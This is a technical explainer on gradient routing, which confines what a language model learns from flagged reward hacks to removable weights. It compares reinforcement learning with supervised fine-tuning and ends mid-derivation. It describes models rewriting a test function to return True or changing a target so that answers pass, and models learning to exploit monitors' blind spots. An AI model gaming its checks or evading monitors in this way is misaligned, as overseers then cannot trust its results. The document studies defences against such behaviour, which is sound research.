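# Quarantining reward hacking in removable weights: on-policy reinforcement learning compared with supervised fine-tuning

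## Reward hacking, removable weights and two ways of training

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns an AI system a high reward in a way its designers did not intend. It arises because the reward in training is usually only a proxy for what the designers want. For example, if a model is rewarded for writing programs that pass a set of tests, training strengthens whatever passes the tests, even when the program does not work. Gradient routing is a training method that might contain the problem. It confines what a model learns from suspect examples to a separate set of weights (the adjustable numbers that make up a neural network), which the developers delete before they release the model. Most of the evidence that this works comes from supervised training, where the model learns from a fixed body of text. Reward hacking usually appears in reinforcement learning, where the model generates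 its own training material and a reward determines what is strengthened. The evidence that gradient routing works in reinforcement learning is recent and comes from a handful of experiments.

### A hack and a monitor

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a small coding environment around an arithmetic game. The model receives a few numbers and a target, and must reach the target by ordinary arithmetic, using each number exactly once. For the numbers 44, 19 and 35 and a target of 98, a correct answer is 44 + 19 + 35. The puzzle comes as two Python files. The file solution.py holds the numbers, the target and a blank for the expression, and test.py holds the function that checks the answer. The model returns its own versions of both files, so it can cheat by rewriting the checking function to return True for any expression, or by changing the target to an easier number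 to reach.

Khalifa and colleagues can define a hack exactly because the arithmetic is easy to verify separately. They give each episode, meaning one prompt and the model's answer, two scores. The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test passes. The true reward is 1 if the expression solves the puzzle as originally set. A hack is an episode with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. They use only the proxy reward in training.

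Developers seldom have access to the true reward, but they can build a monitor, a classifier that flags episodes that look like hacks. A monitor may be a keyword rule, a second language model acting as judge, or a probe on the internal activations of the model being trained. All of these miss some hacks, and the misses tend to follow a pattern. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, deliberately used a monitor with such a blind spot. In the arithmetic game, it flags every episode that swaps in a trivial test and nothing else, so it misses hacks that only delete the rule about using each number once. A patterned blind spot is worse than random error because a model can learn the pattern. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found that models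 still hacked in most training runs when penalized by realistic monitors. Simulated monitors with purely random errors worked as well or better at equal or lower accuracy.

### Gradient routing

A neural network learns in small, repeated steps. In each step, the training program runs an example through the network, computes how to change each weight to improve the result (the gradient), and adjusts the weights slightly in that direction. Ordinarily, every example can change every weight. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) proposed multiplying the gradient by a mask that depends on the example. A mask value of 1 lets the gradient through and 0 blocks it, so the developer decides which examples may change which weights. The mask applies only to the backward pass, which computes the gradients. All the weights still take part in the forward pass, which produces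 the network's output.

To remove something from a model, Cloud and colleagues apply this in a sequence they call Expand, Route, Ablate:

1. Expand: add new weights to the network, for instance extra neurons in some of its layers. These weights are the quarantine.
2. Route: train on all the data, but let flagged examples update only the quarantine. Unflagged examples update the quarantine and also the shared weights, meaning the trainable weights that will stay in the model.
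3. Ablate: delete the quarantine, or set it to zero. The result is the deployed model.

GRAFT, Ward and colleagues' method, follows the same sequence using two small modules added alongside a frozen language model. The developers later remove one of the modules.

The middle step is the weak point because an undetected hack is not flagged, so it updates the shared weights as well as the quarantined ones. Leakage is any unwanted behaviour or knowledge that the shared weights pick up, and it remains after ablation.

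A developer with a monitor could more simply drop flagged examples from training or penalise them. Dropping them still trains the model on every undetected hack. Penalising them changes what the training rewards, and the highest-reward behaviour may then be the hack that the monitor misses. Cloud and colleagues produced this second failure in a toy world, a five-by-five grid in which an agent walks to one of two squares, a wanted "diamond" or an unwanted "ghost". The supervisor could tell which square the agent had reached only in some episodes, and the agent could perceive which squares were under supervision. When the reward punished observed visits to the ghost, the agent learned to avoid supervised ghosts and walk to nearby unsupervised ones. Dropping the unlabelled episodes did not help either, because the agent then never learned the task. With gradient routing, Cloud and colleagues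 used the same partial labels to decide which of two sub-networks each episode would update, then ran the agent on the diamond sub-network alone. At a supervision level of 5 per cent, it performed about as well as the alternatives did with six times as much supervision. The policy network had only 273,000 parameters, so the experiment does little more than demonstrate the idea.

Ward and colleagues give the corresponding argument for language models. Their monitor determines which weights an update changes but doesn't affect the reward, so an episode gets no extra reward for evading the monitor. This argument applies to the full model, including the quarantine. For the shared weights alone, routing seems much like filtering, since both keep out the flagged hacks and let the undetected ones through. If routing leaks less than filtering, the reason must be the quarantine's presence during training.

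Cloud and colleagues offer such a reason, which they call absorption. They posit it in three parts:

- Routing a limited set of examples into a region of the network creates features there that are useful for a broader task.
- Those features then take part in the model's predictions on related examples that nobody routed, and reduce the errors on them.
- Because the errors are already smaller, the network does not learn the same features elsewhere.

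In the arithmetic game, the hypothesis would be that training on flagged episodes teaches the quarantine something general about tampering with the checker. When an undetected hack then deletes a single rule from the checker, the quarantine would already make that answer likely, leaving little for the shared weights to learn. Whether features learned from one kind of hack carry over to another is an empirical question, and the hypothesis fails where they do not.

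The idea came partly from an experiment in which Cloud and colleagues trained a language model while routing only the token for "California" (a token is a word or word fragment) into one dimension of the model's internal state. Afterwards, the tokens most closely aligned with that dimension included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, which they had not routed. The effect seems to depend on the quarantine being active on every example. It did not appear with DEMix, a method that gives each kind of data its own module and runs only one module at a time, so features in the unwanted module cannot help with unlabelled examples.

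Absorption remains a hypothesis. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) measured gradients in a supervised model with the masks off and found that unwanted text mostly updated the quarantine, as expected if absorption occurs. Ward and colleagues saw no such strong separation in exploratory reinforcement learning runs, and list absorption as one of three mechanisms that could explain their results.

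### Fixed data and self-generated data

Supervised fine-tuning takes a fixed dataset $D$ of prompts $q$ with answers $o$ and raises the probability of every token in every answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it. If $\pi_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, and $|o|$ is the number of tokens in the answer, the weights move in the direction

$$
\mathbb{E}_{(q,o)\sim D}\left[\frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o|}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})\right].
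$$

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate every answer in the dataset, so a hack updates the weights just as an honest solution does.

On-policy reinforcement learning starts from prompts alone. The current model samples answers, the environment scores them, and training makes each answer more or less probable according to its score. Then the updated model samples again. Leaving out some stabilising terms, the direction is

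$$
\mathbb{E}_{q,\; o\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid q)}\left[\hat{A}(q,o)\,\frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o|}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})\right].
$$

The second expression differs from the first in that the model itself generates the answer $o$, and the advantage $\hat{A}$ multiplies the answer's gradient. The advantage is the episode's reward relative to a baseline. A positive advantage makes the answer more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and its size scales the update. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the algorithm used in most of the experiments discussed here, the model answers the same prompt several times. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, including tokens unrelated to a hack.

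A hypothetical group of four answers shows how penalizing or dropping flagged hacks affects undetected ones. The group contains an honest solution, a hack that the monitor flags, a hack that it misses, and a plain failure. Without any intervention, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, and each rewarded answer has an advantage of about 0.58. If a penalty cuts the flagged hack's reward to 0, the average reward falls to 0.5 and the undetected hack's advantage rises to 1. Dropping the flagged hack from the group instead raises that advantage to about 0.71. The honest solution gains as much as the undetected hack in both cases, so the outcome depends on which of the two the model produces more readily, and on a hard problem that may well be the hack.

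### What self-generated data does to leakage

Ward and colleagues split the leakage problem into how often undetected hacks appear in training and how much each one changes the shared weights. Absorption affects the size of that change. The frequency of undetected hacks behaves differently in on-policy reinforcement learning than in supervised fine-tuning.

In supervised fine-tuning, the share of undetected hacks in the training data is fixed before training starts. If 10 per cent of the examples are hacks and the monitor finds half of them, undetected hacks make up 5 per cent of the dataset. That share stays the same through every pass over the data, because what the quarantine learns doesn't change the examples in the dataset.

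In on-policy training, the share of hacks is not constant. Results from Khalifa and colleagues give an idea of how far it can move in training without a quarantine. They fine-tuned several open models on about 15,600 recorded solutions, roughly 1.2 per cent of them hacks, and then continued training with GRPO. The models' hack rates were near zero when the reinforcement learning began. At the final evaluation, one 7-billion-parameter model was hacking in 96 per cent of its answers, though the rates of some other models stayed low throughout.

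A quarantine complicates this, because the episodes are sampled from the pre-ablation model, with the quarantine switched on. Flagged hacks still earn full reward and train the quarantine, which makes the sampling model more inclined to hack. This could raise leakage if the model also produces more hacks that the monitor misses, and more of those train the shared weights. It could also lower leakage, because a model that already earns full reward from flagged hacks gets no extra reward for finding an undetected kind, and if every answer in a GRPO group earns the same reward, every advantage in the group is zero. The deployed model may generate few or none of the episodes that shape it, so its behaviour after ablation is partly an extrapolation. The open question is how much hacking reaches the shared weights, compared with training on fixed data, and whether that amount depends on how credit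 is assigned and on whether the mask covers whole episodes or single tokens.

### Three measures of leakage

The simplest measure is the hack rate after ablation, which is the share of the deployed model's answers that are hacks on prompts where hacking is possible. Counting the kinds of hack that the training monitor misses requires a better check than that monitor. In the arithmetic game, this check is a held-out copy of the test function.

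A raw hacking rate can mislead if the model already hacked before the training being studied. Ward and colleagues first fine-tuned their model for the arithmetic game on the recorded solutions of Khalifa and colleagues, and it hacked in 4.7 per cent of its answers before any reinforcement learning. A rate of 4 per cent after ablation would therefore not indicate leakage in this model, though it would in one that started at zero. Comparing the deployed model with its own starting point partly corrects for this. However, shared weights that have become better at solving the puzzle honestly may hack less as a result, which could mask a small amount of leakage.

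Shilov and colleagues measure leakage as equivalent exposure to unwanted data. They train a series of ordinary models on all the wanted text plus increasing amounts of unwanted text, and plot how well each model predicts unwanted text against the amount it was trained on. They then take a model trained with routing, delete its quarantine, and use the curve to find how much unwanted text an ordinary model would have needed to do equally well. Leakage is that amount divided by the amount of unwanted text that went unflagged in the routed run. A value of 0 means that the shared weights learned nothing from the unflagged text, and 1 means that they learned as much from it as an ordinary model would have. Filtering scores 1 by definition, because a filtered model is an ordinary model trained on whatever the filter missed. For the largest model in their leakage experiments, leakage stayed at or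 below 0.02 with up to 40 per cent of the unwanted text unflagged.

Equivalent exposure is more informative than a hack rate because it relates what leaked to what could have leaked. However, it requires the experimenter to fix the amount of unwanted data in advance. In on-policy training, the run itself determines that amount, and an ordinary model given the same starting conditions would generate a different one. Hack rates are therefore the usual measure in reinforcement learning, and a hack rate of 1 per cent is not the same quantity as a leakage of 0.01.

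## Supervised evidence: removing a topic from a model during pretraining

Shilov and colleagues obtained their low leakage figures in pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, when a network starts from random weights and learns to predict the next token across a large body of text. At this stage, developers want to keep out knowledge of certain topics, such as virology. They judge the result by the loss, the model's average prediction error. After ablation, the loss should be high on the unwanted topic and low on everything else.

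### Stories without trees

Cloud and colleagues first tried Expand, Route, Ablate on a 28-million-parameter model trained on 400,000 short children's stories. They chose trees as the unwanted topic and counted any story containing "tree", "forest" or "woodland", singular or plural, as unwanted. These stories made up 20 per cent of the data. The quarantine was 64 extra neurons in each of five layers.

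Within the flagged stories, Cloud and colleagues routed each token according to how much more common it was in tree stories than in the others. "Tree" got the strongest mask and "bird" a weaker one, while "the" trained the whole network as usual. For "tree", the mask value on the original neurons was −0.75 instead of 0, which reverses the gradient, so those neurons learned to make the word less likely while the quarantine learned to make it more likely. This complicates the result, because a model that had only learned to avoid a few words would also do badly on tree stories. To check for this, they compared their model with one that had never seen a tree story. Their model did worse on the unrouted tokens and better on the routed ones, which is the opposite of what word avoidance would produce. They call these measurements preliminary.

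To imitate imperfect labelling, they flagged only some of the tree stories and treated the rest as wanted text. At every labelling rate below 100 per cent, routing and ablation removed more of the model's knowledge of trees than filtering did. This advantage held after they retrained each model on 64 tree stories to see how easily the knowledge came back. But when every tree story was flagged, filtering withstood the retraining best. A control model with the same extra neurons but no routing barely changed when those neurons were ablated, so the routing was responsible for the effect.

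The deployed model also got worse at ordinary stories, in proportion to the amount of text routed. In one sample, the characters search for a toy and find it "under a big, and the boy was very happy". A word such as "tree" seems to be missing after "big".

### Labels on single words

Cloud and colleagues used much narrower labels in two further experiments. One was the "California" experiment, on a model with 303 million parameters. While the model was running, adding a single number to the dimension that held the routed token was enough to steer its text towards California. This shows that the dimension carries the topic, but the rest of the network may carry it too.

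The other experiment tried to remove virology knowledge from a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Cloud and colleagues picked 20 tokens related to virology, among them "virus", "vaccine", "DNA" and "cell", and routed them to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. They tested the model on general web text and on biology text that accompanies WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. Ablating these neurons raised the loss by 1.687 on the biology text and by 1.939 on the general text. They then repaired the model with 32 steps of training on general text, and retrained it on two of the biology documents to see how much ability it recovered. At the best point in the retraining, the loss was still 0.182 above its original value on the biology text, compared with 0.032 on general text. Excluding the 20 routed tokens from the calculation lowered the biology figure only to 0.171, so the damage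 was not limited to those tokens.

However, the effect is selective only after the repair. The damage before the repair suggests that the shared weights had come to depend on the quarantined weights for all kinds of text, since nothing in the training had made the shared weights work alone. Labels on single tokens also ignore context, which Cloud and colleagues expect to matter in some problems.

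### Selective Gradient Masking

Shilov and colleagues' method, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), includes training without the quarantine. It uses a classifier to sort the text into three classes: unwanted, wanted, and unlabelled, which holds any text the classifier can't label confidently. The unwanted and wanted classes get special treatment.

| Class of text | Quarantine in the forward pass | Weights that the text updates |
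|---|---|---|
| Confidently unwanted | On | Quarantine only |
| Confidently wanted | Off (set to zero) | Shared weights only |
| Unlabelled | On | Both |

When the model trains on text confidently labelled as wanted, the quarantine is switched off, as it will be after ablation, so the shared weights learn to predict that text without it. The quarantine has to stay on for unlabelled text, because absorption can work only if the quarantine contributes to the predictions. The confidently labelled text can be a fairly small share of the wanted text, and was 25 per cent of it in one of Shilov and colleagues' two main experiments and 10 per cent in the other.

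SGTM also puts the mask in a different place. In a simplified feed-forward layer, an input $x$ passes through a first weight matrix $W_1$ and a nonlinear function $f$ to give the neurons' activations $h = f(W_1x)$, and a second matrix turns these into the output $y = W_2h$. For a loss $L$, the gradients of the two matrices are

$$
\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_2} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y}\,h^{\top},
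\qquad
\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_1} = \left[\left(W_2^{\top}\frac{\partial L}{\partial y}\right)\odot f'(W_1x)\right]x^{\top}.
$$

Cloud and colleagues masked the gradient at the activations, which is the term in round brackets. This stops $W_1$ from learning through the masked neurons, but not $W_2$, whose gradient does not contain that term, so the shared weights still learn some of what is in a flagged example. Masking at the activations also blocks part of the error signal to earlier layers, which distorts the gradients of weights the developers did not mean to affect. SGTM instead computes every gradient normally and sets those of the shared weights to zero just before the update. In a comparison on Wikipedia text, the model trained with activation masking finished with roughly the losses that a filtered model had reached a fifth of the way through training.

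### How much Spanish leaked

To measure leakage, Shilov and colleagues trained models on English children's stories and a language model's Spanish translations of them, about 1.2 billion tokens in all. Spanish was the unwanted knowledge. In the largest model, with 64 million parameters, the quarantine was one of the 32 attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) in each layer and 64 of the 2,048 feed-forward neurons. They then moved a chosen share of the Spanish stories into the unlabelled class.

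With 20 per cent of the Spanish unlabelled, 144 million Spanish tokens could update the shared weights. After ablation, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on all the English text and 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage is therefore

$$
\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.0067,
$$

or about 0.7 per cent. It took roughly 150 unlabelled tokens to have the effect of one token in ordinary training. This does not mean that the model kept 0.7 per cent of its Spanish. The first examples of a language teach the most, and in the same set-up the loss on Spanish dropped quickly once a filter let even a few stories through.

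For this model, leakage ranged from 0.005 to 0.02 with up to 40 per cent of the Spanish unlabelled. At 40 per cent, the unlabelled text is about 287 million tokens, so even a leakage of 0.02 would equal fewer than 6 million ordinary tokens. Shilov and colleagues repeated the measurements on models of 8, 18 and 34 million parameters and found that larger models leaked less at every share of unlabelled text. They kept the quarantine the same size, so it made up a smaller part of the larger models. But they also gave the larger models more training data, so the trend may not be due to size alone. Even the model with 64 million parameters is very small for a language model.

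The leakage figures may also be somewhat too low. Ablation can make a model assign unreasonably low probabilities to Spanish words, which raises the loss even if the model still has the knowledge. In their other experiments, Shilov and colleagues correct for this after training by fitting an adjustment for each token in the vocabulary. They left the correction out here to simplify the comparison between sizes.

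Measuring how quickly a model relearns a topic helps to tell missing knowledge from hidden knowledge. This test was run on a second SGTM model, which had 254 million parameters and was trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted topic. The labels came from Wikipedia's own topic classifier, so the label errors were natural, such as biology in an article classified as medicine. The deployed SGTM model needed 350 steps of fine-tuning on a mixture that included biology articles to draw level with an ordinary model. A model trained without biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental articles also needed 350 steps, and one trained without biology articles alone needed 325. A finished model treated with a conventional unlearning method needed only 50. The knowledge therefore seems to be largely absent from the SGTM model, although its general knowledge also fell by about as much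 as it would with 5 per cent less training compute. The experiment gives no leakage figure because the amount of biology in the other articles is unknown.

### The evidence for absorption

As evidence for absorption, Shilov and colleagues measured gradients in a finished bilingual model. They ran test stories through it with all masks off and measured the size of the gradient relative to the size of the weights, $\|\nabla_\theta L\|/\|\theta\|$, separately for the quarantine and the shared weights. Spanish stories produced larger relative gradients in the quarantine than in the shared weights, while English stories produced larger ones in the shared weights. Within the quarantine, relative gradients were also far larger for Spanish than for English.

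The shared weights, however, responded almost as strongly to Spanish as to English. This comparison matters most because leakage is what the shared weights learn, and it is the weakest of the four. Shilov and colleagues suggest that a gradient's direction may matter more than its size. Their measurements cannot distinguish between updates of equal size, even though such updates can teach a network quite different things.

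This evidence is also limited because the model had trained with perfect labels and had never seen an unlabelled Spanish story. The gradients show how such a story would change a model whose Spanish is already in the quarantine. They provide little evidence about what would happen early in training, when the quarantine has not learned much and learning Spanish in the shared weights would help the model most.

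One result from the Wikipedia model fits the hypothesis less well, because absorption requires a quarantine that predicts unwanted text well. Even with its quarantine switched on, the model predicted biology only as well as an ordinary model trained with 15 per cent of the compute. Flagged articles presumably held most of the biology in that run, so this was not a direct test. But it suggests that a quarantine can keep knowledge out of the shared weights without becoming good at the topic. When Shilov and colleagues let biology text update the embeddings and some of the other shared weights, the gap before ablation shrank from 85 to 30 per cent of the compute, and ablation then removed biology only a little less effectively than filtering did.

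### Wanted text with a wrong flag

Classifiers also flag some text by mistake. Filtering discards that text and routing sends it to weights that the developers will delete, so both methods lose something useful. In an appendix, Shilov and colleagues compare the two methods on the bilingual stories across a grid of simulated classifiers, which differ in the share of Spanish they correctly flag and the share of English they wrongly flag.

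SGTM removed more Spanish than filtering did at most points on the grid where the classifier missed some of it. Its lead was largest where the classifier caught between 40 and 80 per cent. SGTM usually did worse than filtering on English, but the gap shrank as the classifier got less accurate, so routing makes most sense for a developer whose labels are poor. The design helps SGTM in one respect, because 10 per cent of the English text stayed correctly labelled as wanted however bad the simulated classifier was. A developer with such a classifier would have to find that clean text in some other way.

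### Several topics, each with its own module

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) report the newest result of this kind in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They wanted a developer to be able to give different users access to different knowledge from a single model, so they gave the model a removable module for each of four topics: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. They call the method gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM).

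GRAM is less strict than SGTM. In the main experiments, a batch of flagged text always updates its own module, but half the time it also updates the shared weights. Roland and colleagues deliberately allow some leakage because training the shared weights on more text makes them better at everything. As they raised the frequency of these extra updates from never to always in a 26-million-parameter story model, both wanted and unwanted knowledge in the shared weights increased.

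They also varied how often a module was on while the model trained on wanted text, which is relevant to the damage in the virology experiment. When a module was always on, the model came to depend on it and performed much worse once it was removed. When a module was on a moderate amount of the time, the model performed about as well on wanted text without it as with it.

Roland and colleagues score their models by compute ratio. If $\ell(M,D)$ is the loss of model $M$ on text $D$, $M_0$ is an ordinary model trained on everything, and $L_D(s)$ is the loss of $M_0$ after $s$ training steps, then

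$$
\mathrm{CR}(M,D) = \frac{L_D^{-1}\big(\ell(M,D)\big)}{L_D^{-1}\big(\ell(M_0,D)\big)}.
$$

A compute ratio of 0.6 means that $M$ predicts the text as well as the ordinary model did 60 per cent of the way through its training. The experiment most relevant to leakage used a 400-million-parameter model and removed the labels from half of all the training text. Unlabelled text ran through every module and updated all the weights. After ablation of all four modules, GRAM's average compute ratio on the unwanted topics was 0.60. The ratio was 0.85 both for filtering and for a method that trains a model on filtered text, freezes it, and adds a small adapter for each topic. On wanted text, GRAM's ratio was slightly lower than filtering's, at 0.96 against 0.99. These figures are averages over three training runs.

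A compute ratio of 0.60 does not mean that leakage is 0.60, because a model that has never seen a virology paper can still predict much of its ordinary English and so scores well above zero. On the story data, filtering with perfect labels gave a ratio of 0.78 on the unwanted topics. The result therefore supports the ranking of the methods at a larger size than Shilov and colleagues tried, but it can't be compared directly with their figure of 0.7 per cent.

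Roland and colleagues also trained models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size. All the text in those runs was correctly labelled, and the two largest sizes had only one run each. The runs show that routing still works in larger models when all unwanted text is flagged. The only evidence that leakage falls as models get larger comes from the bilingual experiment.

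Roland and colleagues think absorption is the likely reason for GRAM's advantage when labels are missing, but they have not investigated this directly. They also found that, in 100-million-parameter models with full labels, the training procedure mattered more than whether the modules were small feed-forward networks or low-rank adapters (pairs of thin matrices added to existing layers), which made little difference. This is relevant to fine-tuning methods, which typically use adapters.

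### From a topic to a rewarded strategy

In all three papers, routing works better than filtering when labels are missing. The papers are not fully independent, because Alex Cloud is an author of each. Except for the small gridworld, their experiments use a fixed body of text, so the quarantined weights could not add unflagged material to the training data.

In the experiments on trees, on Spanish and on GRAM with half the labels missing, the missing labels were also spread at random. The flagged text was therefore representative of the unflagged text, so what the quarantine learned from one applied to the other. Monitors for reward hacking tend to miss particular kinds of hack, which is a harder case for absorption. The results with virology tokens and the Wikipedia classifier are closer to this case, and both favour routing, but neither includes a measure of leakage.

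The models also all started from random weights, so a quarantine was in place before any training on the topic. Reinforcement learning usually starts from a model that has finished pretraining and can already write a test function that returns True. To hack, its shared weights need to acquire only a tendency to use that existing skill. Roland and colleagues say they do not know whether instruction tuning or reinforcement learning from human feedback would reinforce the separation or erode it.

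A model may also need far less training to learn a tendency than to learn a language. Khalifa and colleagues' recorded solutions contained only about 190 hacks, yet one of the models fine-tuned on them hacked almost constantly after reinforcement learning. Leakage of 0.7 per cent leaves a model with very poor Spanish, but the same fraction of a rewarded strategy could be enough for further training to build on.

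## How one training update is divided between shared and quarantined weights

Ward and colleagues start GRAFT from a finished language model, whereas in pretraining, developers can reserve weights for the quarantine before the network has learned anything. GRAFT freezes all of the finished model's weights, adds two small modules of equal size, called adapters, to every layer, and trains only those. The RETAIN adapter holds the shared weights, $\theta_R$, and the FORGET adapter holds the quarantined weights, $\theta_F$.

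Each adapter works beside the layer's existing feed-forward network. It reads the same input $x$ and adds its own output to the total:

$$
y = \mathrm{MLP}(x) + g_R(x) + g_F(x),
\qquad
g(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}x)\odot W_{\text{up}}x\big).
$$

MLP is the frozen feed-forward network. Inside each adapter, $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ turn the input into the activations of a few extra neurons, and $W_{\text{down}}$ writes the result back into the model. Because $W_{\text{down}}$ starts at zero, the adapters initially have no effect on the output. SiLU is a smooth nonlinear function, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. In the 8-billion-parameter model, each adapter has 64 neurons per layer, and the two adapters together are about 0.7 per cent of the size of the base model. Ablation means dropping $g_F(x)$ from the sum.

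The symbol $\pi_{R+F}$ stands for the pre-ablation model, with both adapters on, and $\pi_R$ for the deployed model, with the quarantine off.

### The steps of one update

One round of GRAFT training goes as follows:

1. The pre-ablation model $\pi_{R+F}$ answers prompts from the target environment, which is the one where hacking pays. It answers each prompt several times, and the environment scores every answer.
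2. The deployed model $\pi_R$ answers prompts from a second environment, the anchor environment, where hacks should not be possible. That environment scores these answers too.
3. The monitor sorts the target episodes into flagged and unflagged.
4. The training program computes every episode's advantage. It takes the episode's reward, subtracts the average reward of the unflagged answers in the same group, and divides by the standard deviation of all the rewards in the group.
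5. It computes each episode's gradient and multiplies it by a coefficient that depends on the kind of episode and on the adapter.
6. A modified version of Adam, a common optimizer, turns the gradients into changes in the weights.

The coefficients in step 5 are the routing mask:

| Episode | Quarantine | Coefficient for the shared weights | Coefficient for the quarantine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, target environment | On | 0 | 2 |
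| Unflagged, target environment | On | 1 | 1 |
| Anchor environment | Off | 1 | 0 |

For the 8-billion-parameter model, a round has 1,024 target episodes and 64 anchor episodes, which the program splits into four successive updates. For the 135-million-parameter model, a round has 512 target episodes and 128 anchor episodes, which the program uses in a single update. When training ends, Ward and colleagues keep $\pi_R$.

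The monitor affects this procedure through the coefficients and through the average in step 4. It never changes the reward of a target episode.

### Why the loss splits into episodes

GRPO comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which proposed it to avoid training a second network, often as large as the model itself, to predict rewards and serve as the baseline. For an episode $\tau$ with prompt $q$, answer $o$ and advantage $\hat{A}$, Ward and colleagues write the loss as

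$$
\ell(\pi,\tau,\hat{A}) = -\frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o|}\Big[\min\big(\rho_t\hat{A},\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{lo}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{hi}})\,\hat{A}\big)-\beta D_t\Big],
\qquad
\rho_t=\frac{\pi(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})}.
$$

The ratio $\rho_t$ is a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model sampled the answer. It starts at 1, where the gradient is the advantage times the gradient of the log-probability, and drifts away from 1 once an update has changed the weights. Clipping stops a token from contributing to the gradient when its probability has moved far enough in the direction of its advantage. In the 8-billion-parameter runs, the limits are a fall of 20 per cent and a rise of 28 per cent, and clipping can take effect from the second of the four updates. The last term penalises drift from the frozen base model,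 which $D_t$ estimates as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The penalty's weight $\beta$ is 0.05 for the small model and zero for the large one.

Routing by episode needs a loss that is a sum over episodes. At first sight GRPO doesn't provide one, because every advantage depends on the rewards of the whole group. But the rewards are known numbers by the time the program computes gradients, and it treats the advantages as constants. The episodes then have no other connection, so the gradient for adapter $X$, either $R$ or $F$, is

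$$
g_X = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\tau} c_X(\tau)\,\nabla_{\theta_X}\,\ell\big(\pi_\tau,\tau,\hat{A}_\tau\big),
$$

where $N$ is the number of episodes in the update, $\pi_\tau$ is the version of the model that produced the episode, and $c_X(\tau)$ is the coefficient from the table. The coefficient multiplies everything the episode contributes, including the KL term. Each episode's loss is itself a sum over tokens, so the same algebra would allow masks on single tokens.

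A simple implementation would need separate passes through the network for each kind of episode. Ward and colleagues avoid most of this extra computation with custom code, and estimate that an update on one episode takes about as much compute as in ordinary adapter training.

### Eight answers to one prompt

This worked example uses an invented group of eight answers to show what the baseline in step 4 does. Four are hacks that the monitor flags, one is a hack that it misses, and one is an honest solution. These six each earn a reward of 1. The other two fail and earn 0.

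When rewards are 0 or 1 and $k$ of $G$ answers succeed, the population standard deviation is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, the form used in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026). For this group, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{12}/8\approx 0.433$ and the average reward is 0.75. With the standard baseline, each success has an advantage of $0.25/0.433\approx 0.577$ and each failure has an advantage of $-0.75/0.433\approx -1.732$. Some programs use the sample standard deviation instead, which gives slightly smaller advantages with the same signs.

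The shared weights train on only four of these answers: the undetected hack, the honest solution and the two failures. The four answers' advantages sum to −2.309. The training signal for the shared weights would be mostly negative because the mask has removed four of the six successes and neither of the failures.

GRAFT's baseline is 0.5, the average over the four unflagged answers, while the standard deviation still covers all eight. The undetected hack and the honest solution now have an advantage of 1.155 and the failures have −1.155, so these four advantages sum to zero. The table also includes two alternatives that use no routing. One filters out the flagged answers before computing anything, and the other subtracts a penalty of 2 from their rewards.

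| Method | Flagged hack | Undetected hack | Honest solution | Failure | Sum over the four unflagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing, standard baseline | +0.577 | +0.577 | +0.577 | −1.732 | −2.309 |
| Routing, GRAFT's baseline | +1.155 | +1.155 | +1.155 | −1.155 | 0 |
| Filtering | – | +1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Penalty of 2 | −0.905 | +1.508 | +1.508 | +0.302 | +3.618 |

The drawback of GRAFT's baseline is that it doubles the undetected hack's advantage from 0.577 to 1.155, which is more than under filtering but less than under the penalty. The penalty also reinforces plain failures, because they now score above average. GRAFT differs from both in the first column, where a flagged hack has the same advantage as an undetected one, so training doesn't favor undetected hacks over flagged ones in the pre-ablation model.

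The effect grows as hacking spreads. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) covers methods that shift the group average by a fixed offset $\delta$. GRAFT's $\delta$ is −0.25 for this group, but it changes with the group's answers. If a fraction $f$ of the answers are flagged hacks with a reward of 1, and the unflagged answers have an average reward of $\bar{r}_u$, the offset is $-f(1-\bar{r}_u)$. A group of 16, the size used for the 8-billion-parameter model, might contain 14 flagged hacks, one undetected hack and one failure. The undetected hack's advantage would then be 0.26 with the standard baseline and 2.07 with GRAFT's. An honest solution in its place would get the same increase in advantage.

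### Whether the baseline changes what the shared weights learn

Ward and colleagues chose their baseline because the standard one made the deployed model's performance unstable. They argue that the change does not affect the policy the model learns in expectation, since policy gradients do not depend on the baseline, but they add that this is only approximately true. An unflagged answer's own reward is part of its baseline, and a flagged answer's is not. In the group of eight, this shrinks the unflagged advantages to three quarters of what they would be if each answer were compared with the other three unflagged answers. If a group has only one unflagged answer, its advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from a single honest solution among 15 flagged hacks, or from a single undetected hack.

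The mask itself is a larger complication. The usual condition, given in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), is that the baseline must not depend on the action taken. It works because the probabilities of all possible answers sum to 1, so

$$
\sum_o \pi(o)\,\nabla\log\pi(o)=\nabla\sum_o\pi(o)=0,
$$

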